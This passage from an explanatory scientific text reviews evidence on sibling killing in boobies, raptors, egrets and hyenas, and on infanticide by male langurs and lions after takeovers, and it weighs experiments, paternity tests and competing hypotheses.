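An older chick that waited until food ran short would face a stronger younger chick. Anderson showed how much the age gap matters by replacing unhatched eggs in ten nests with chicks that had hatched elsewhere that day, which shortened the gap to one or two days. The table gives the proportion of younger chicks that the older chick had not ejected within 20 days, in these nests and in untouched ones.

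| Gap between hatchings | Nests | Juniors not ejected within 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (experimental) | 7 | 71% |
| 2 days (experimental) | 3 | 33% |
| 3 days | 9 | 11% |
| 4 days or more | 74 | 1% |

The experimental samples are tiny, but the trend fits the two natural exceptions, untouched broods in which both chicks lived past ten days. In those broods the senior chick had grown unusually slowly and weighed only 1.3 and 1.7 times as much as the junior. Anderson concluded that early killing is nearly certain when the chicks hatch more than about three days apart. In most broods the gap is well over three days.

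Blue-footed booby chicks hatch about three and a half days apart. That gap would be long enough for frequent early killing if they behaved like Nazca boobies, but young blue-footed chicks rarely die that way, so the hatching gap does not fully explain early siblicide.

A spared junior also eats a great deal. Anderson found that parents with two evenly matched 20-day-old chicks were already bringing as much food a day as a single chick needs at its peak, around day 80. Killing early seems to do the senior almost no harm. Humphries and colleagues compared seniors whose sibling had hatched with seniors whose sibling's egg had failed, and found no difference in their survival, size, growth or return to the colony as adults. What the senior loses by attacking, *c* in the condition for killing, is therefore close to zero if it strikes while its rival can barely lift its head.

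Killing the junior early leaves no replacement if the senior later dies. Of the 1,901 two-chick broods, 557 had no living chick by the time the young should have been nearly independent. In some of these, the senior died long after killing the junior, which might otherwise have survived in its place. Most of the insurance benefit to the parents comes before the junior hatches (302 of the 326 rescues), partly because the senior kills the junior so soon afterward.

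### Full siblings, and an experiment that stopped the killing

The finding that Nazca booby nestmates are full siblings is based on the DNA of 54 chicks. Researchers tested 22 of them for *Female sexual agency and frequent extra-pair copulations, but no extra-pair paternity* and the other 32 for an earlier study. At least 18 of the 54 came from second-laid eggs.

The timing of copulation explains why outside males fathered none of these chicks. Breeding females had 23 percent of their copulations with outside males, but these almost stopped in the four days before laying, the only time when sperm can fertilize the egg. Between the first egg and the second, 6 of 92 copulations were with an outside male. Because the sample was only 54 chicks, the true rate of outside paternity could still be as high as 7 percent. At that rate, average relatedness between nestmates would be about 0.47 instead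 of 0.5, which would lower the senior chick's threshold for killing by less than a tenth. Low relatedness therefore cannot explain the killing.

Anderson measured whether a senior chick gains enough by killing its full sibling to make up for the loss. The usual explanation for single-chick broods in ocean-going seabirds was that parents could not bring enough food for two. In *Evolution of Obligate Siblicide in Boobies. 2* (1990), Anderson prevented senior chicks from killing their siblings and compared these two-chick broods with ordinary single-chick broods. Parents of two brought more food and fledged more young, even though each chick in a pair was more likely to die than a single chick. The parents showed no major additional harm in the short term. Anderson concluded that food limitation did not explain the single-chick brood.

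He estimated that the chicks in the peaceful pairs also had higher inclusive fitness than the single chicks, which is harder for the theory of killing to explain. If so, *S* is smaller than *T* + *rJ*, and the senior lowers its inclusive fitness by killing its sibling, as Nazca booby seniors nearly always do. Parent-offspring conflict cannot explain the killing either, because it requires the senior to do better alone while the parents would do better with two.

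Anderson offered several possible explanations. The manipulation may have distorted the estimates. Chicks raised in pairs may also have poorer prospects after leaving the nest than chicks raised alone, which a count of fledglings would miss. The 2025 paternity paper gives this some independent support. It notes that in poor years Nazca booby parents don't fully meet the needs of even a single daughter, and that daughters, which are larger than sons, survive less well after fledging as a result. A chick that shared its meals with a sibling could be worse off still. Anderson's observations for the 1989 paper also fell between two El Niño events, in seasons when the boobies bred successfully. If the experiment took place in those years, it measured what a senior chick gives up in good seasons but not in bad ones.

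His last suggestion is that killing may persist because other chicks kill. In an invented example, a chick alone in the nest survives with probability 0.60, and each of two peaceful chicks survives with probability 0.42. Where all chicks are peaceful, a senior that spares its sibling has an inclusive fitness of 0.42 plus half of 0.42, or 0.63, which is more than the 0.60 it would get by killing. Now suppose nearly all chicks are killers and a gene for sparing is rare. If the senior carries the gene, a full sibling has an even chance of carrying it too. If the junior carries it, both chicks are peaceful, and an average of 0.84 carriers survive. If it doesn't, it will attack once it has grown, and if either chick is then equally likely to win, the senior survives with probability 0.30. Sparing therefore leaves an average of 0.57 surviving carriers, compared with 0.60 if the senior killed. The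 gene fails to spread, although both parents and chicks would do better if every chick spared its sibling.

The risk that a spared junior will later turn on its sibling would explain why a senior kills when two chicks could live, but nobody has shown that this is why Nazca boobies do it. The explanation depends on how often spared juniors attack, which is hard to measure because seniors almost never leave one alive long enough. In Anderson's shortened-gap nests, many juniors were still present at 20 days, so evenly matched chicks don't always kill each other right away. Earlier work on masked boobies reported that one chick eventually kills the other even when the two start out the same size.

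### Small clutches, low feeding rates and long lives

Anderson's experiment could not measure how two-chick broods affect the parents over a lifetime, which matters most in long-lived birds. *Broodmate aggression and life history variation in accipitrid birds of prey* bears on this because it linked aggression among chicks to a slow life history. Redondo and colleagues scored each of the 65 raptor species from 0 (no aggression seen) to 3 (frequent or long fights, severe injuries or killing). Fourteen species scored 0 and 31 scored 3, including Verreaux's eagle, the crowned eagle and the bearded vulture, in which the senior chick almost always kills its sibling.

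Large raptors are more aggressive than small ones, but they also take longer to grow, lay fewer eggs and feed their chicks less often. Once the researchers accounted for a species' clutch size and feeding rate, they found that its body mass and the time its chicks spend in the nest added almost nothing to predictions of aggression.

A low feeding rate could mean that food is scarce or that parents hold back effort to protect their own survival. To choose between these explanations, the researchers compared causal models in which the chain of effects starts from feeding rate, body mass or clutch size. Of 1,225 possible models, 53 fitted the data and 21 were worth comparing. Models that started from clutch size received about 61 percent of the support, and the other two groups about 19 percent each. All 21 included a direct effect of feeding rate on aggression.

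Other details also count against food scarcity as the explanation. Species that catch their prey less often feed their chicks less often, but the chicks are no more aggressive. Tropical osprey chicks fight more than temperate ones, and earlier fieldwork found that this was not because their parents brought less food. Simmons first suggested in the 1980s that chicks fight so as to fledge in good condition for later competition over breeding sites.

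A slow life history plausibly explains the aggression, but the evidence is not firm. A model with 61 percent of the support within a set can still be wrong if the set leaves out the right model, and this set could not include lifespan, which was inferred from clutch size and feeding effort. Species' scores were based on anywhere from 1 to 343 broods. Feeding visits are also a poor measure of meals, because a raptor mother feeds her chicks several meals from one carcass. A score of 3 covers both chicks that fight hard and chicks that always kill, so the comparison shows what favors fierce competition in general, and it is less clear why some species kill every time.

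### Hormones and what becomes of the killers

Nazca booby chicks must be ready to fight to the death within days of hatching, which blue-footed booby chicks don't do at that age. In *Perinatal Androgens and Adult Behavior Vary with Nestling Social System*, Müller, Brennecke and colleagues (2008) measured androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone, in the blood of chicks of both species within a day of hatching. Except for second-hatched chicks, Nazca chicks had at least three times the level of comparable blue-footed chicks. An unhatched egg in the nest made no difference to a Nazca chick's level. The researchers infer that the difference between the species dates from before hatching. They had found earlier that testosterone rises further in both Nazca chicks while they fight.

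High androgen levels early in life can also alter an animal's later behavior. Nazca booby adults without chicks of their own regularly approach unguarded chicks in the colony and court them, peck them or try to mate with them, with no obvious benefit to themselves. Most Nazca chicks have cuts or bare patches from these visits.

Because the researchers had followed the colony for decades, they could look up what 108 of these adults had done as hatchlings. All came from two-egg clutches, where some had killed a sibling and others had hatched beside an egg that failed. The killers visited chicks more often because they made more aggressive visits. They were no more likely than the others to court chicks or try to mate with them.

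A second comparison was with blue-footed boobies at a colony in Peru where nests were about as dense as on Española. Nazca boobies made about 40 times as many visits per hour as blue-footed boobies relative to the number of non-breeding adults, and about four times as many relative to the number of unguarded chicks. None of 1,473 medium-sized blue-footed chicks had the wounds that most Nazca chicks have.

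Müller and colleagues interpret the visits as a side effect of hormones that help a hatchling win its fight. In their view, selection favors the hormones despite this effect because losing the fight is fatal. Adult visitors had lower testosterone than other adults in an earlier study, so their current testosterone does not explain the aggression. But nobody had changed a chick's hormones and waited to see how it behaved as an adult. The killers differ from other adults both in their hormones and in having fought, and the experience of fighting might have shaped them. The researchers proposed altering hormone levels around hatching and following the birds for years.

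## Chicks and cubs that kill siblings when food runs short

Blue-footed boobies are close relatives of Nazca boobies, but blue-footed chicks often grow up together. Hugh Drummond of the National Autonomous University of Mexico and his colleagues have studied the species for decades on Isla Isabel, off Mexico's Pacific coast. *Parental overproduction allows siblicidal bird to adjust brood size* (Bizberg-Barraza, Rodríguez and Drummond, 2024) reports that about 47 percent of broods there have one chick, 44 percent have two and 9 percent have three. Every chick fledges in 60 percent of two-chick broods and in 42 percent of three-chick broods. Siblicide in this species is facultative, meaning that it happens in some broods and not others, and food largely determines when it happens.

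### Dominance before killing

Blue-footed booby chicks hatch about four days apart, so the older chick has a large head start. It begins to attack when it is five to nine days old, but far less often than a young eagle does. In *Agonism and dominance in nestling birds*, Drummond gives an average of 2.9 pecks a day over the first 60 days, with the highest rate between 10 and 20 days of age. The younger chick pecks back a little at first and then gives up. When threatened, the younger chick points its bill down and turns its face away, which seems to discourage further pecking.

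Junior chicks learn to be subordinate, and the role lasts. In 1992 Drummond and Osorno paired chicks from different nests. Chicks that had dominated a sibling at home attacked the stranger, and chicks that had been subordinate gave in to it, even when the two were about the same size. They then paired 12 dominant chicks with subordinates that were on average 32 percent heavier. In the first three days, 11 of the 12 smaller birds pecked more often than their larger nestmates. Eight of the larger birds fought back, but at most one gained control. In 54 natural broods of a brother and a sister, dominance reversed only once, although a sister that hatches second outgrows her brother at about 37 days.

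A junior that has learned to submit is still easy to attack weeks later, so waiting is safer for the senior. A blue-footed senior can therefore see how much food its parents bring before it kills, which a Nazca senior can't safely do if its rival will soon fight back.

When there is enough food, the senior takes more than half but leaves the junior a good deal. In the first week of life, seniors get 26 percent more feeds than juniors at the same age. When both chicks survive, the junior is 11 percent lighter at 20 days but catches up by about 79 days. A senior sometimes stops attacking in the middle of a meal and lets the junior eat beside it. Two research teams concluded from such observations that seniors take less than they could. Lougheed and Anderson also found signs that parents suppress attacks soon after hatching.

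### The weight at which restraint ends

Senior chicks whose siblings die are usually underweight themselves. *Long-term insights into who benefits from brood reduction*, a 2025 study by Drummond's group, summarizes records from five seasons. A day or two before the junior died, seniors weighed on average 22 to 26 percent less than the average senior in the year of fastest growth. These records don't show whether hunger made the seniors attack, because a brood short of food might lose its weakest chick even without attacks.

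In 1989 Drummond and Cecilia García Chavelas tested this by taping the senior chick's neck so that it couldn't swallow. Mock and colleagues report that seniors pecked their nestmates three to four times as often with the tape on as without it, and then received a greater share of the food. In older broods, pecking increased about a day after the taping, when the senior had lost about 20 percent of its weight. After the researchers removed the tape, pecking fell back toward its earlier rate. Drummond's group later reported a three- to fivefold increase in pecking at a weight deficit of 20 to 25 percent, and about 20 percent more feeds for the senior. Researchers used the same method in *Hormonal Correlates of Dominance and Starvation-induced Aggression in Chicks* (1996) to keep chicks aged 15 to 20 days from eating for 48 hours.

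The rise and fall in pecking is good evidence that hunger makes a senior chick more aggressive. The tape did not stop the parents from bringing food, so the senior seems to respond more to its own condition than to the amount of food they bring. Its weight is a useful cue because it reflects many days of feeding, while a single missed meal is weak evidence about the season. But the experiment measured pecking, and the evidence that such attacks end in death comes from weights recorded before natural deaths.

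An older blue-footed booby chick usually kills its younger sibling indirectly, by keeping it from feeding until it starves or by driving it out of the nest, where adult neighbors attack it. Victims live for 18 days on average, compared with 3.3 days in one study of masked boobies.

### Lack's hypothesis and thirty years of sea temperatures

If Lack's explanation of extra eggs is right, the last chick should survive when food is plentiful and die when it is short. Bizberg-Barraza and colleagues tested this with records from 1989 to 2019. They had no counts of fish, so they used sea surface temperature and the concentration of chlorophyll, a plant pigment that indicates how much plankton is in the water. Warm surface water keeps cold, nutrient-rich water from rising, which leaves less plankton for sardines and anchovies. Chicks were lighter at 70 days when the sea was warmer and had less chlorophyll.

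The researchers then searched for the weeks in which these measures best predicted the loss of a chick from a two-chick brood. The risk rose sharply when the week's lowest temperature was above 27.4°C or its highest chlorophyll reading was below 1.3 milligrams per cubic meter. The last-hatched chick died in 76 percent of the nests that lost a chick. Deaths followed warm water by only about half a week, although farther north, in the Gulf of California, warm water predicts fish numbers over the following two weeks better than it predicts current numbers. The researchers suggest that parents may feed their chicks less because they expect a shortage, or that warm water immediately puts fish out of reach.

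In two-chick broods, the last-hatched chick survived beside its sibling in about 60 percent of nests and replaced a dead sibling in about 6 percent. So about 90 percent of its value to the parents was extra value, the gain from raising both chicks, whereas a second Nazca booby egg is almost entirely insurance against losing the first. This strongly supports Lack's explanation of the extra chick.

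An experiment on blackbirds also supported Lack's explanation of staggered hatching. Broods shrank only when food was poor, and the surviving chicks then received more food and grew better. The evidence from boobies is mixed. Osorno and Drummond (1995), in *The function of hatching asynchrony in the blue-footed booby*, created broods whose chicks hatched together. One chick still became dominant, and the subordinate grew poorly and often died, as juniors do in ordinary broods. However, broods with the natural hatching interval fought less and took 30 percent fewer feeds in the first ten days. When the researchers lengthened the interval to eight days, juniors suffered more attacks and grew more slowly.

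Mock and Bonnie Ploger had found something similar when they swapped eggs between cattle egret nests. Chicks that hatched together fought more, and more of them died. Chicks that hatched three days apart fought little, but the youngest got little to eat. Parents raised young most efficiently at the natural interval of a day and a half. The interval seems to save parents effort in both species, and a booby chick can become dominant without a gap in hatching.

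### Who gains when a chick dies

Milk snakes on Isla Isabel swallow booby hatchlings in the first few days of life, which comes close to the ideal test of removing younger siblings at random. Bizberg-Barraza and colleagues compared 153 first-hatched fledglings whose siblings had disappeared this way with 947 that had shared the nest for at least six days. Overall, the chicks raised alone were no heavier for their size. But when the sea was warm, chicks with a sibling weighed less for their size than chicks raised alone, and the gap widened by about 95 grams for each standard deviation of warming. Fledglings weigh about 1,600 grams.

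One would expect this if killing benefited the killer only in poor conditions. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because it includes only chicks that fledged and so omits any senior chick that starved beside its sibling. It also assumes that snakes take hatchlings as often from good parents as from bad ones.

The 2025 study compared families in which one of two chicks died with families in which both fledged. Of 4,677 two-chick broods, 71 percent fledged both chicks and 16 percent lost one. The parents abandoned another 9 percent, and 3 percent lost one chick and then the other. The 71 percent is higher than the 2024 study's 60 percent, probably because the 2024 figure includes broods that lost a hatchling to snakes.

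| Outcome | One chick died | Both fledged |
|---|---|---|
| Mother survived to the next season | 64% | 47% |
| Father survived to the next season | 58% | 50% |
| Senior fledgling later bred | 47% | 45% |
| Junior fledgling later bred | 37% | 39% |
| Lifetime fledglings of sons that bred | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| Lifetime fledglings of daughters that bred | 1.70 | 1.61 |

Only the mothers showed a clear benefit. The reported figure of about 16 percent must mean percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and its range of uncertainty only just excludes no difference. Mothers bring about three times as much food as fathers, so it makes sense that they would save more effort. The mothers that survived did not lay earlier or raise more young the next season than other mothers.

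An experiment on Nazca boobies gives some support to the idea that mothers can gain when one chick kills the other. *The Mark of Cain*, a magazine article by Mealy, reports that when Anderson kept both chicks alive, about 15 percent fewer of the mothers returned to breed the following year. If blue-footed booby mothers gain in the same way, a killing also makes future siblings more likely, which narrows the conflict between the mother and the senior chick. Drummond told Mealy that parents and senior chicks "cooperate as if their fitness interests were congruent".

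Survivors were no more likely to breed than chicks from intact broods, and those that bred did not live longer or raise more young. The researchers conclude that a killing gives the survivor an adequate upbringing but no further advantage. However, the gain from killing is the difference between how the survivor did and how the same hungry chick would have done if it had spared its sibling. Chicks in intact broods had mostly been well fed, so matching them may have been a large improvement for a senior that was more than a fifth underweight.

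Seniors that lost a sibling may have been in slightly worse condition than those that did not. The study reports an average body condition of 1,574 grams for both groups, but the raw averages were 1,549 grams for seniors that had lost a sibling and 1,665 grams for the others, although their wing bones were equally long. The statistical model was set up to assume that any effect was probably within one or two units of zero. If the unit was a gram, as the results suggest, that assumption almost rules out a difference of 100 grams, whatever the data. The model's range for the difference, less than two grams either way, is also far too narrow when only 421 seniors had lost a sibling and weights vary by about 240 grams. Part of the raw difference may come from poor seasons, when more chicks die, but the finding of equal condition is not secure.

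### Egrets and herons

Great egret chicks start fighting within days of hatching, before the fights affect who gets the food, and fight about five times a day. They jab at each other's heads until one crouches, flees or hangs its head outside the nest. By about two weeks, a brood of three has a stable order, and the youngest often hesitates even to beg.

Mock first tried to explain the fighting by how parents deliver food. Great blue herons in Texas usually give their chicks very large pieces, and the chicks seldom fight. Great egrets feed their chicks small pieces from the bill, and a chick can monopolize these by intimidating its siblings. In 1984 Mock had great egrets raise heron chicks. The chicks quickly learned to take food from the bill and began to attack each other as siblicidal species do. Heron chicks in Quebec, whose own parents bring small prey, also fight vigorously. This suggested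 that chicks fight over food they can seize, whether or not it is scarce.

Gonzalez-Voyer and Drummond (2007), in *Is broodmate aggression really associated with direct feeding?*, object that the heron and egret studies did not control adequately for hunger, which could explain the fighting if the egret parents underfed the herons. They watched nine two-chick cattle egret broods in Veracruz for six hours a day. The chicks ate from the nest floor until they were about 8 to 12 days old, then switched to taking food from the parent's bill. Attacks peaked before the switch and then fell almost to zero, whereas they should have increased if bill feeding triggered aggression. Senior chicks took 58 percent of the food in bill feeds when they attacked and 60 percent when they didn't.

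The timing is evidence against feeding method as a trigger for attacks. It fits better with the idea that older chicks attack early to establish dominance, which secures their food later. But nine broods are too few to rule out a modest effect of feeding method, and no chick died in any of them during the observations.

In 1987, Mock, Lamey and Ploger published experiments on food supply. Mock and colleagues report that heron and egret chicks appeared to fight just as much regardless of how much food was available, but they cite the egret work as evidence that extra food often reduces deaths. The number of rivals did affect fighting. Egret chicks stopped fighting when a brood shrank from three to two, and they could start again when researchers returned the third chick.

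Scarcity therefore does not seem to start the fighting in egrets, although it affects how many chicks die. Gonzalez-Voyer and Drummond consider the question unresolved, because Creighton and Schnell clearly showed in 1996 that poorly fed chicks were more aggressive. Death rates also vary by place. The youngest chick died in 33 percent of 100 three-chick cattle egret broods in Oklahoma, 67 percent of 15 in Texas and 85 percent of those in a South African population.

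Evidence from birds of prey is also inconsistent. Osprey chicks may take turns feeding when their parents deliver food at a high rate, and when parents deliver less, older chicks often attack younger ones without killing them outright. But tropical osprey chicks were not more aggressive because their parents brought less food. In *Turning tables*, a 2023 study of three-chick red kite broods, chicks pecked each other 186 times a day when food was plentiful, 115 times when it was average and 141 times when it was poor. The figure for plentiful days is so uncertain that the true rate could be lower than on poor days, so the study does not show that either plenty or hunger makes kites fight.

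### Spotted hyenas

Spotted hyenas usually bear twins. The cubs are born with their front teeth and very high androgen levels, and they can already move well. Laurence Frank, a biologist at Berkeley, told Mealy that within minutes of birth a cub tries to bite its sibling's neck and shoulders and shake it. The fighting is worst on the first day and establishes which cub is dominant within a few days. The dominant cub then gets more milk and grows faster, while the subordinate often dies of its wounds or of malnutrition.

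Long-term observations in the Serengeti showed that hyena cubs there killed their litter mates mainly when milk was short, which led biologists to revise their earlier description of hyenas as obligate killers of their litter mates. Serengeti mothers often travel far from the den to hunt migrating herds, so their cubs can go for days without nursing. Like egret chicks, the cubs fight before a shortage can affect them, and the milk supply then helps determine whether the subordinate lives. Observation alone cannot separate the effect of milk from the effect of the mother's condition, since a mother that supplies little milk may also be in poor condition.

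### Hunger as a trigger and scarcity as a cause of selection

Hunger can set off an attack within days. Scarcity over many generations can also favor a tendency to attack, even in animals that attack when they are full. Verreaux's eagle chicks kill their siblings with several kilograms of prey in the nest, so immediate hunger cannot be the trigger. Yet Mock and colleagues note that eagles that always kill generally receive less food than those that kill only sometimes, as expected if long-term scarcity had favored the habit. The comparison of 65 raptor species suggests slow life histories as the explanation instead, so the role of scarcity across species remains in dispute.

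The neck-taping experiment shows what makes a blue-footed senior attack, but not whether the attack leaves it with more descendants. *Is Obligate Siblicidal Aggression Food Sensitive?* reports another experiment on what triggers attacks, this time in brown boobies, which kill in most broods. Researchers paired young birds and varied how much the older one ate. The less it ate, the more often it pushed its nestmate out. Hunger can therefore affect when a senior attacks even in a species that usually kills. Spadefoot toad tadpoles respond to hunger in a similar way. According to Mealy, the cannibals among them tend to spit out their siblings, especially when the cannibals are not too hungry.

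The snake comparison and the mothers' survival help to estimate how much the rest of a family gains from a chick's death, which bears on the long-run cause. The sea temperature records show that chicks die when food is short, but not whether hungry older chicks attack more or weak younger ones simply starve.

Mock and colleagues suggest that hunger triggers attacks in some species and not in others because current food is a useful cue only if it predicts future food. An egret's food supply changes unpredictably from day to day, so one good meal is a poor reason to stop fighting. But a booby chick that is a fifth below its expected weight has probably been underfed for several days. A comparison of many species would support the idea if aggression depended more on food where supplies were steadier.

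For selection to favor siblicide through food, the killer must also eat more afterward, which does not always happen. Ploger found in 1997 that surviving pelican chicks received no more food after their nestmate died. *Siblicide provides food benefits for raptor chicks* (2002) argues the opposite for birds of prey. If the pelican result is typical of siblicidal seabirds, the survivor may benefit mainly because it no longer has to fight, and its parents because they have less food to bring.

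## Male langurs and lions that kill infants after a takeover

Siblings that kill usually gain food, whereas a male langur or lion that kills infants after a takeover can breed sooner, because the infants' mothers become fertile sooner. This matters because he may not hold his position for long. Biologists call this sexually selected infanticide and have argued for fifty years about whether it explains the deaths they record.

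### How a death saves the newcomer time

A nursing mother usually can't conceive, so the time a male saves by killing her infant depends on how long she would have kept nursing. Zhao, Pan and Borries, who studied leaf monkeys, note that a male can gain more time in species where nursing lasts long relative to pregnancy. They say this is why infanticide seems to be most frequent in primates, particularly Old World monkeys.

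A few months can determine whether a male langur's infant survives the next takeover. In an invented example, a male takes over a troop in which a mother has just given birth. He will hold the troop for 24 months, pregnancy takes 6 months, and an infant is safe from the next male once it is 12 months old. If he spares the infant, its mother nurses it and conceives again in month 12. She gives birth in month 18, so his own infant is only 6 months old when a rival ousts him, and the rival may kill it. If he kills the infant, the mother conceives in month 2 and gives birth in month 8. His own infant is then 16 months old when he loses the troop, and is safe from the next male.

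The result depends on how long the male stays. Suppose that mothers always conceive again when their last infant is 12 months old, so that births come 18 months apart, and that every new male kills the infants he can. The table shows how many of a male's infants by one mother reach the safe age before he loses the troop.

| Tenure | If he kills her infant | If he spares it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0 | 0 |
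| 24 months | 1 | 0 |
| 34 months | 1 | 1 |
| 42 months | 2 | 1 |
| 52 months | 2 | 2 |

Killing a newborn gives a male one more surviving infant if he stays for 20 to 30 months or for 38 to 48 months, and makes no difference for tenures in between. He can't know how long he will stay, so selection acts on the average gain across tenures. If tenures longer than 20 months are spread evenly, killing gives him an average of about 0.56 more surviving infants for each mother of a newborn.

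Killing is an advantage even if no other male kills. In that case every infant a male sires is safe after he leaves, so his success with a given mother depends on how often he can make her pregnant in his 24 months. A killer can do so twice, in months 2 and 20, while a male that spares her infant can do so only once, in month 12. A tendency to kill can therefore spread while it is still rare.

The benefit of killing also depends on the infant's age. The mother of a 6-month-old would conceive in month 6 even if the infant lived, so killing it saves 4 months instead of 10, and killing a 10-month-old saves nothing. A male should also spare an infant that is probably his own. In this example, killing an infant that would otherwise have survived lowers his fitness if the chance that he is its father exceeds about 56 percent, even if attacking carries no risk of injury.

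Chapman and Hausfater (1979) built a mathematical model of langur infanticide and compared its predictions about male tenure with field data. Three direct estimates of average tenure agreed with the model. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test because other models might predict similar values.

### Three tests of the hypothesis

Researchers can check the hypothesis against individual killings. Gielen, Louwerse and Sterck (2022), in *The Older the Better*, set out three conditions for it:

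- The victim is not the killer's offspring.
- Its death makes the mother conceive sooner than she would have if it had lived.
- The killer sires her next infant.

Paternity tests can show whether the first and third conditions hold. For the second, researchers usually compare the inter-birth intervals of mothers whose infants died with those of mothers whose infants lived, because they can't observe both outcomes for the same infant.

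In species with a short breeding season, a male gains nothing by killing last year's infant if mothers give birth every year regardless. As the zoologist Dieter Lukas told Zimmer (2014), who reported for the New York Times on a comparison of 260 mammal species, "he has to wait anyway". But if a mother with a surviving infant gives birth only every second year, losing the infant may let her breed a season earlier.

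A male can meet the first condition without recognizing his own offspring. Gielen and colleagues describe a simple rule by which he could judge paternity from whether and how often he mated with the mother before she conceived. Borries, Launhardt and Epplen (1999) found signs of such a rule in langurs. Males seemed to treat mating with a potentially fertile female as evidence of paternity and to disregard mating with a female that was already pregnant.

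A killing that meets all three conditions benefited the killer, but that doesn't show that selection favored infanticide because of this benefit. A new male that killed an infant by accident would usually be unrelated to it, and he would often sire the mother's next infant because he now holds the troop. To distinguish adaptation from accident, researchers also need to know which infants males attack, when, and how persistently.

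### Hanuman langurs

The Japanese primatologist Yukimaru Sugiyama saw adult males in one-male langur groups kill several infants, and in 1965 he suggested that such killings might be a regular occurrence. Hrdy explained them through her work at Mount Abu. Time reports that she observed langurs there for 1,500 hours between 1971 and 1975 and documented the disappearance of 39 infants around the time of takeovers.

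Most of these killings are inferred. According to Daly and Perry, Hrdy or a local informant saw a new male fatally attack an infant only a few times, and Hrdy concluded that similar attacks probably explained the other disappearances. She also estimated that only half of all langurs survive infancy, so some of the 39 would probably have died of other causes without a takeover. The Abu records show that infants vanish when new males arrive and that new males sometimes kill, but not how many of the 39 died that way or who fathered the infants born afterward.

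Researchers at Ramnagar in southern Nepal had better evidence. Langur troops there usually contain several adult males, and the females breed seasonally. Between 1990 and 1996, six observers saw seven adult males make 25 attacks on 11 infants in five groups. They saw only one infant die in an attack, but classed seven other cases as presumed or likely infanticide. Infanticide accounted for between 31 and 63 percent of deaths in the first two years of life, depending on how many of the uncertain cases are counted.

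Nearly all the attackers had joined the infant's group after the infant was conceived or born. When an infant died early enough, its mother gave birth again sooner.

In *DNA analyses support the hypothesis that infanticide is adaptive in langur monkeys*, Borries, Launhardt and colleagues (1999) tested paternity in 16 cases of attempted or successful infanticide for which they had DNA from both the male and the infant. The attacker was not the father in any of them. They also tested four infants born to mothers that had lost one to infanticide, and the presumed killer was the likely father of all four.

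The first result is stronger. If each attacker had a one-in-four chance of being the father, all 16 attacks would fall on other males' infants by chance about once in a hundred times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the same few males attacked repeatedly. The second result depends on only four births. According to Moore, paternity tests of 29 Ramnagar infants found that the top-ranking male in a troop sired 57 percent of them on average. A male with that share would father four infants in a row about one time in ten, so the data show that killers can expect to sire the next infant often, but not that they nearly always do. A male still gains on average even if he sometimes fails.

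### Lions

Lions live in prides of related females with their cubs. One or more males hold a pride until stronger males drive them out. The males usually form a coalition, often of brothers or cousins. A new coalition tends to kill the small cubs and drive away the older ones, many of which can't yet feed themselves.

The British zoologist Brian Bertram studied lions in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park in the early 1970s. In 1975 he reported that cubs died more often after new males arrived, and that lionesses that lost their cubs bred again sooner. A lioness usually has her next litter about two years after the last if her cubs survive, but she can give birth again in well under a year if they die.

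The biologists Craig Packer and Anne Pusey began running the Serengeti lion study in 1978. They found that a mother that lost her cubs began mating again within days or weeks, but usually took several months to conceive after a takeover. This delay reduces the time males save by killing cubs, and is probably one of the females' defenses. Male coalitions typically kept a pride for two to three years, and larger coalitions kept it longer.

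With rounded figures, these times give the same result as the langur example. Suppose a coalition takes over a pride when a lioness has newborn cubs, and holds it for 30 months. If the males spare the cubs, her next litter is born in month 24 and is 6 months old when the coalition loses the pride. If they kill the cubs and she gives birth again in month 9, the new litter is 21 months old by then. Cubs of that age are far more likely to survive a takeover than cubs of 6 months.

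Packer and Pusey attributed about a quarter of lion cub deaths in the first year of life to infanticide. Other causes included starvation and predators. But few of the small cubs alive when a new male arrives survive the takeover.

Lions meet the first and third conditions mainly because of how prides work. Newly arrived males can't have fathered the cubs already there unless they mated with the females earlier. In 1991, Packer, Pusey and several geneticists published DNA tests of dozens of Serengeti cubs and found that males of the resident coalition had fathered all of them. One of the killer's partners may father the next litter instead of him. If that partner is his brother, the litter adds half as much to the killer's inclusive fitness as his own cubs would.

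### Crowding and disturbance

The oldest objection is that males kill because crowding or human interference has disturbed their normal social life. Its supporters could point out that langur infanticide seemed to occur regularly at some sites and never at others. If selection had favored infanticide throughout the species, it was hard to see why some populations lacked it.

In the 1980s, Paul Newton argued that infanticide depends on the proportion of troops with a single male. In such troops, a new male almost always replaces the old one abruptly, and the infants he finds are not his. In multi-male troops, newcomers can join gradually, and the males already present may have fathered some of the infants. Moore collected counts of 238 langur troops, 172 of which had one adult male.

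Single-male troops are common in some places and rare in others. Moore found them most often at intermediate densities, with a peak somewhere around 70 langurs per square kilometer. He argues that this depends on whether a territory is worth defending. At high densities, too many rivals challenge a male for him to keep the troop to himself. At low densities, troops live so far apart that a male without one would have to travel long distances to watch several, so he does better to stay with one troop and wait for the top male to weaken.

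Density was only weakly related to the number of males per troop, explaining about a quarter of the variation across 23 sites and 6 percent in Newton's older compilation of the data. Moore's account is a reasonable explanation of why killing varies between places, but it needs better evidence.

However, the crowding hypothesis can be tested without his curve, because langurs also kill infants at uncrowded sites. Ramnagar had about 26 langurs per square kilometer, which is low for the species. A newcomer to a multi-male troop there can also gain by killing infants. The top-ranking male sires more than half of the infants, so a newcomer that reaches the top benefits from a mother's early return to fertility almost as much as he would in a single-male troop.

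Disturbance may still explain some killings in other animals. An 11-year study of a reintroduced herd of Przewalski's horses recorded attacks on foals after only 5 of 39 takeovers. In four of the five, the stallion was not the foal's father. But the deaths didn't shorten the mothers' birth intervals, only one of the five stallions sired the mother's next foal, and mothers avoided the males that had attacked. All the attackers were zoo-bred and had grown up in unnatural social groups. The evidence from the horses failed two of the three tests that the langur evidence from Ramnagar passed, so the tests can count against the hypothesis as well as for it.

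### Few witnesses, and Dagg's case against the lions

The second objection is that biologists have seen far fewer killings than they have counted. Hrdy and Hausfater conceded in *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide* that the early field reports of langurs and lions were sketchy. At Abu, most of the 39 infants disappeared. Even at Ramnagar, a team with six observers saw only one killing in six years.

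An attack lasts seconds or minutes, and observers can't watch every troop all day, so they are likely to miss some killings. But missed sightings could explain the lack of witnesses for any number of supposed killings, so comparing death rates gives better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of small cubs disappear in an ordinary month and 70 percent disappear in the month after a takeover. About 10 of every 100 cubs would have died anyway, so the takeover accounts for about 60 of the 70 deaths. Some of those 60 might have starved because their mothers fled from the new males, so researchers still need witnessed attacks or wounded bodies to show how the cubs died.

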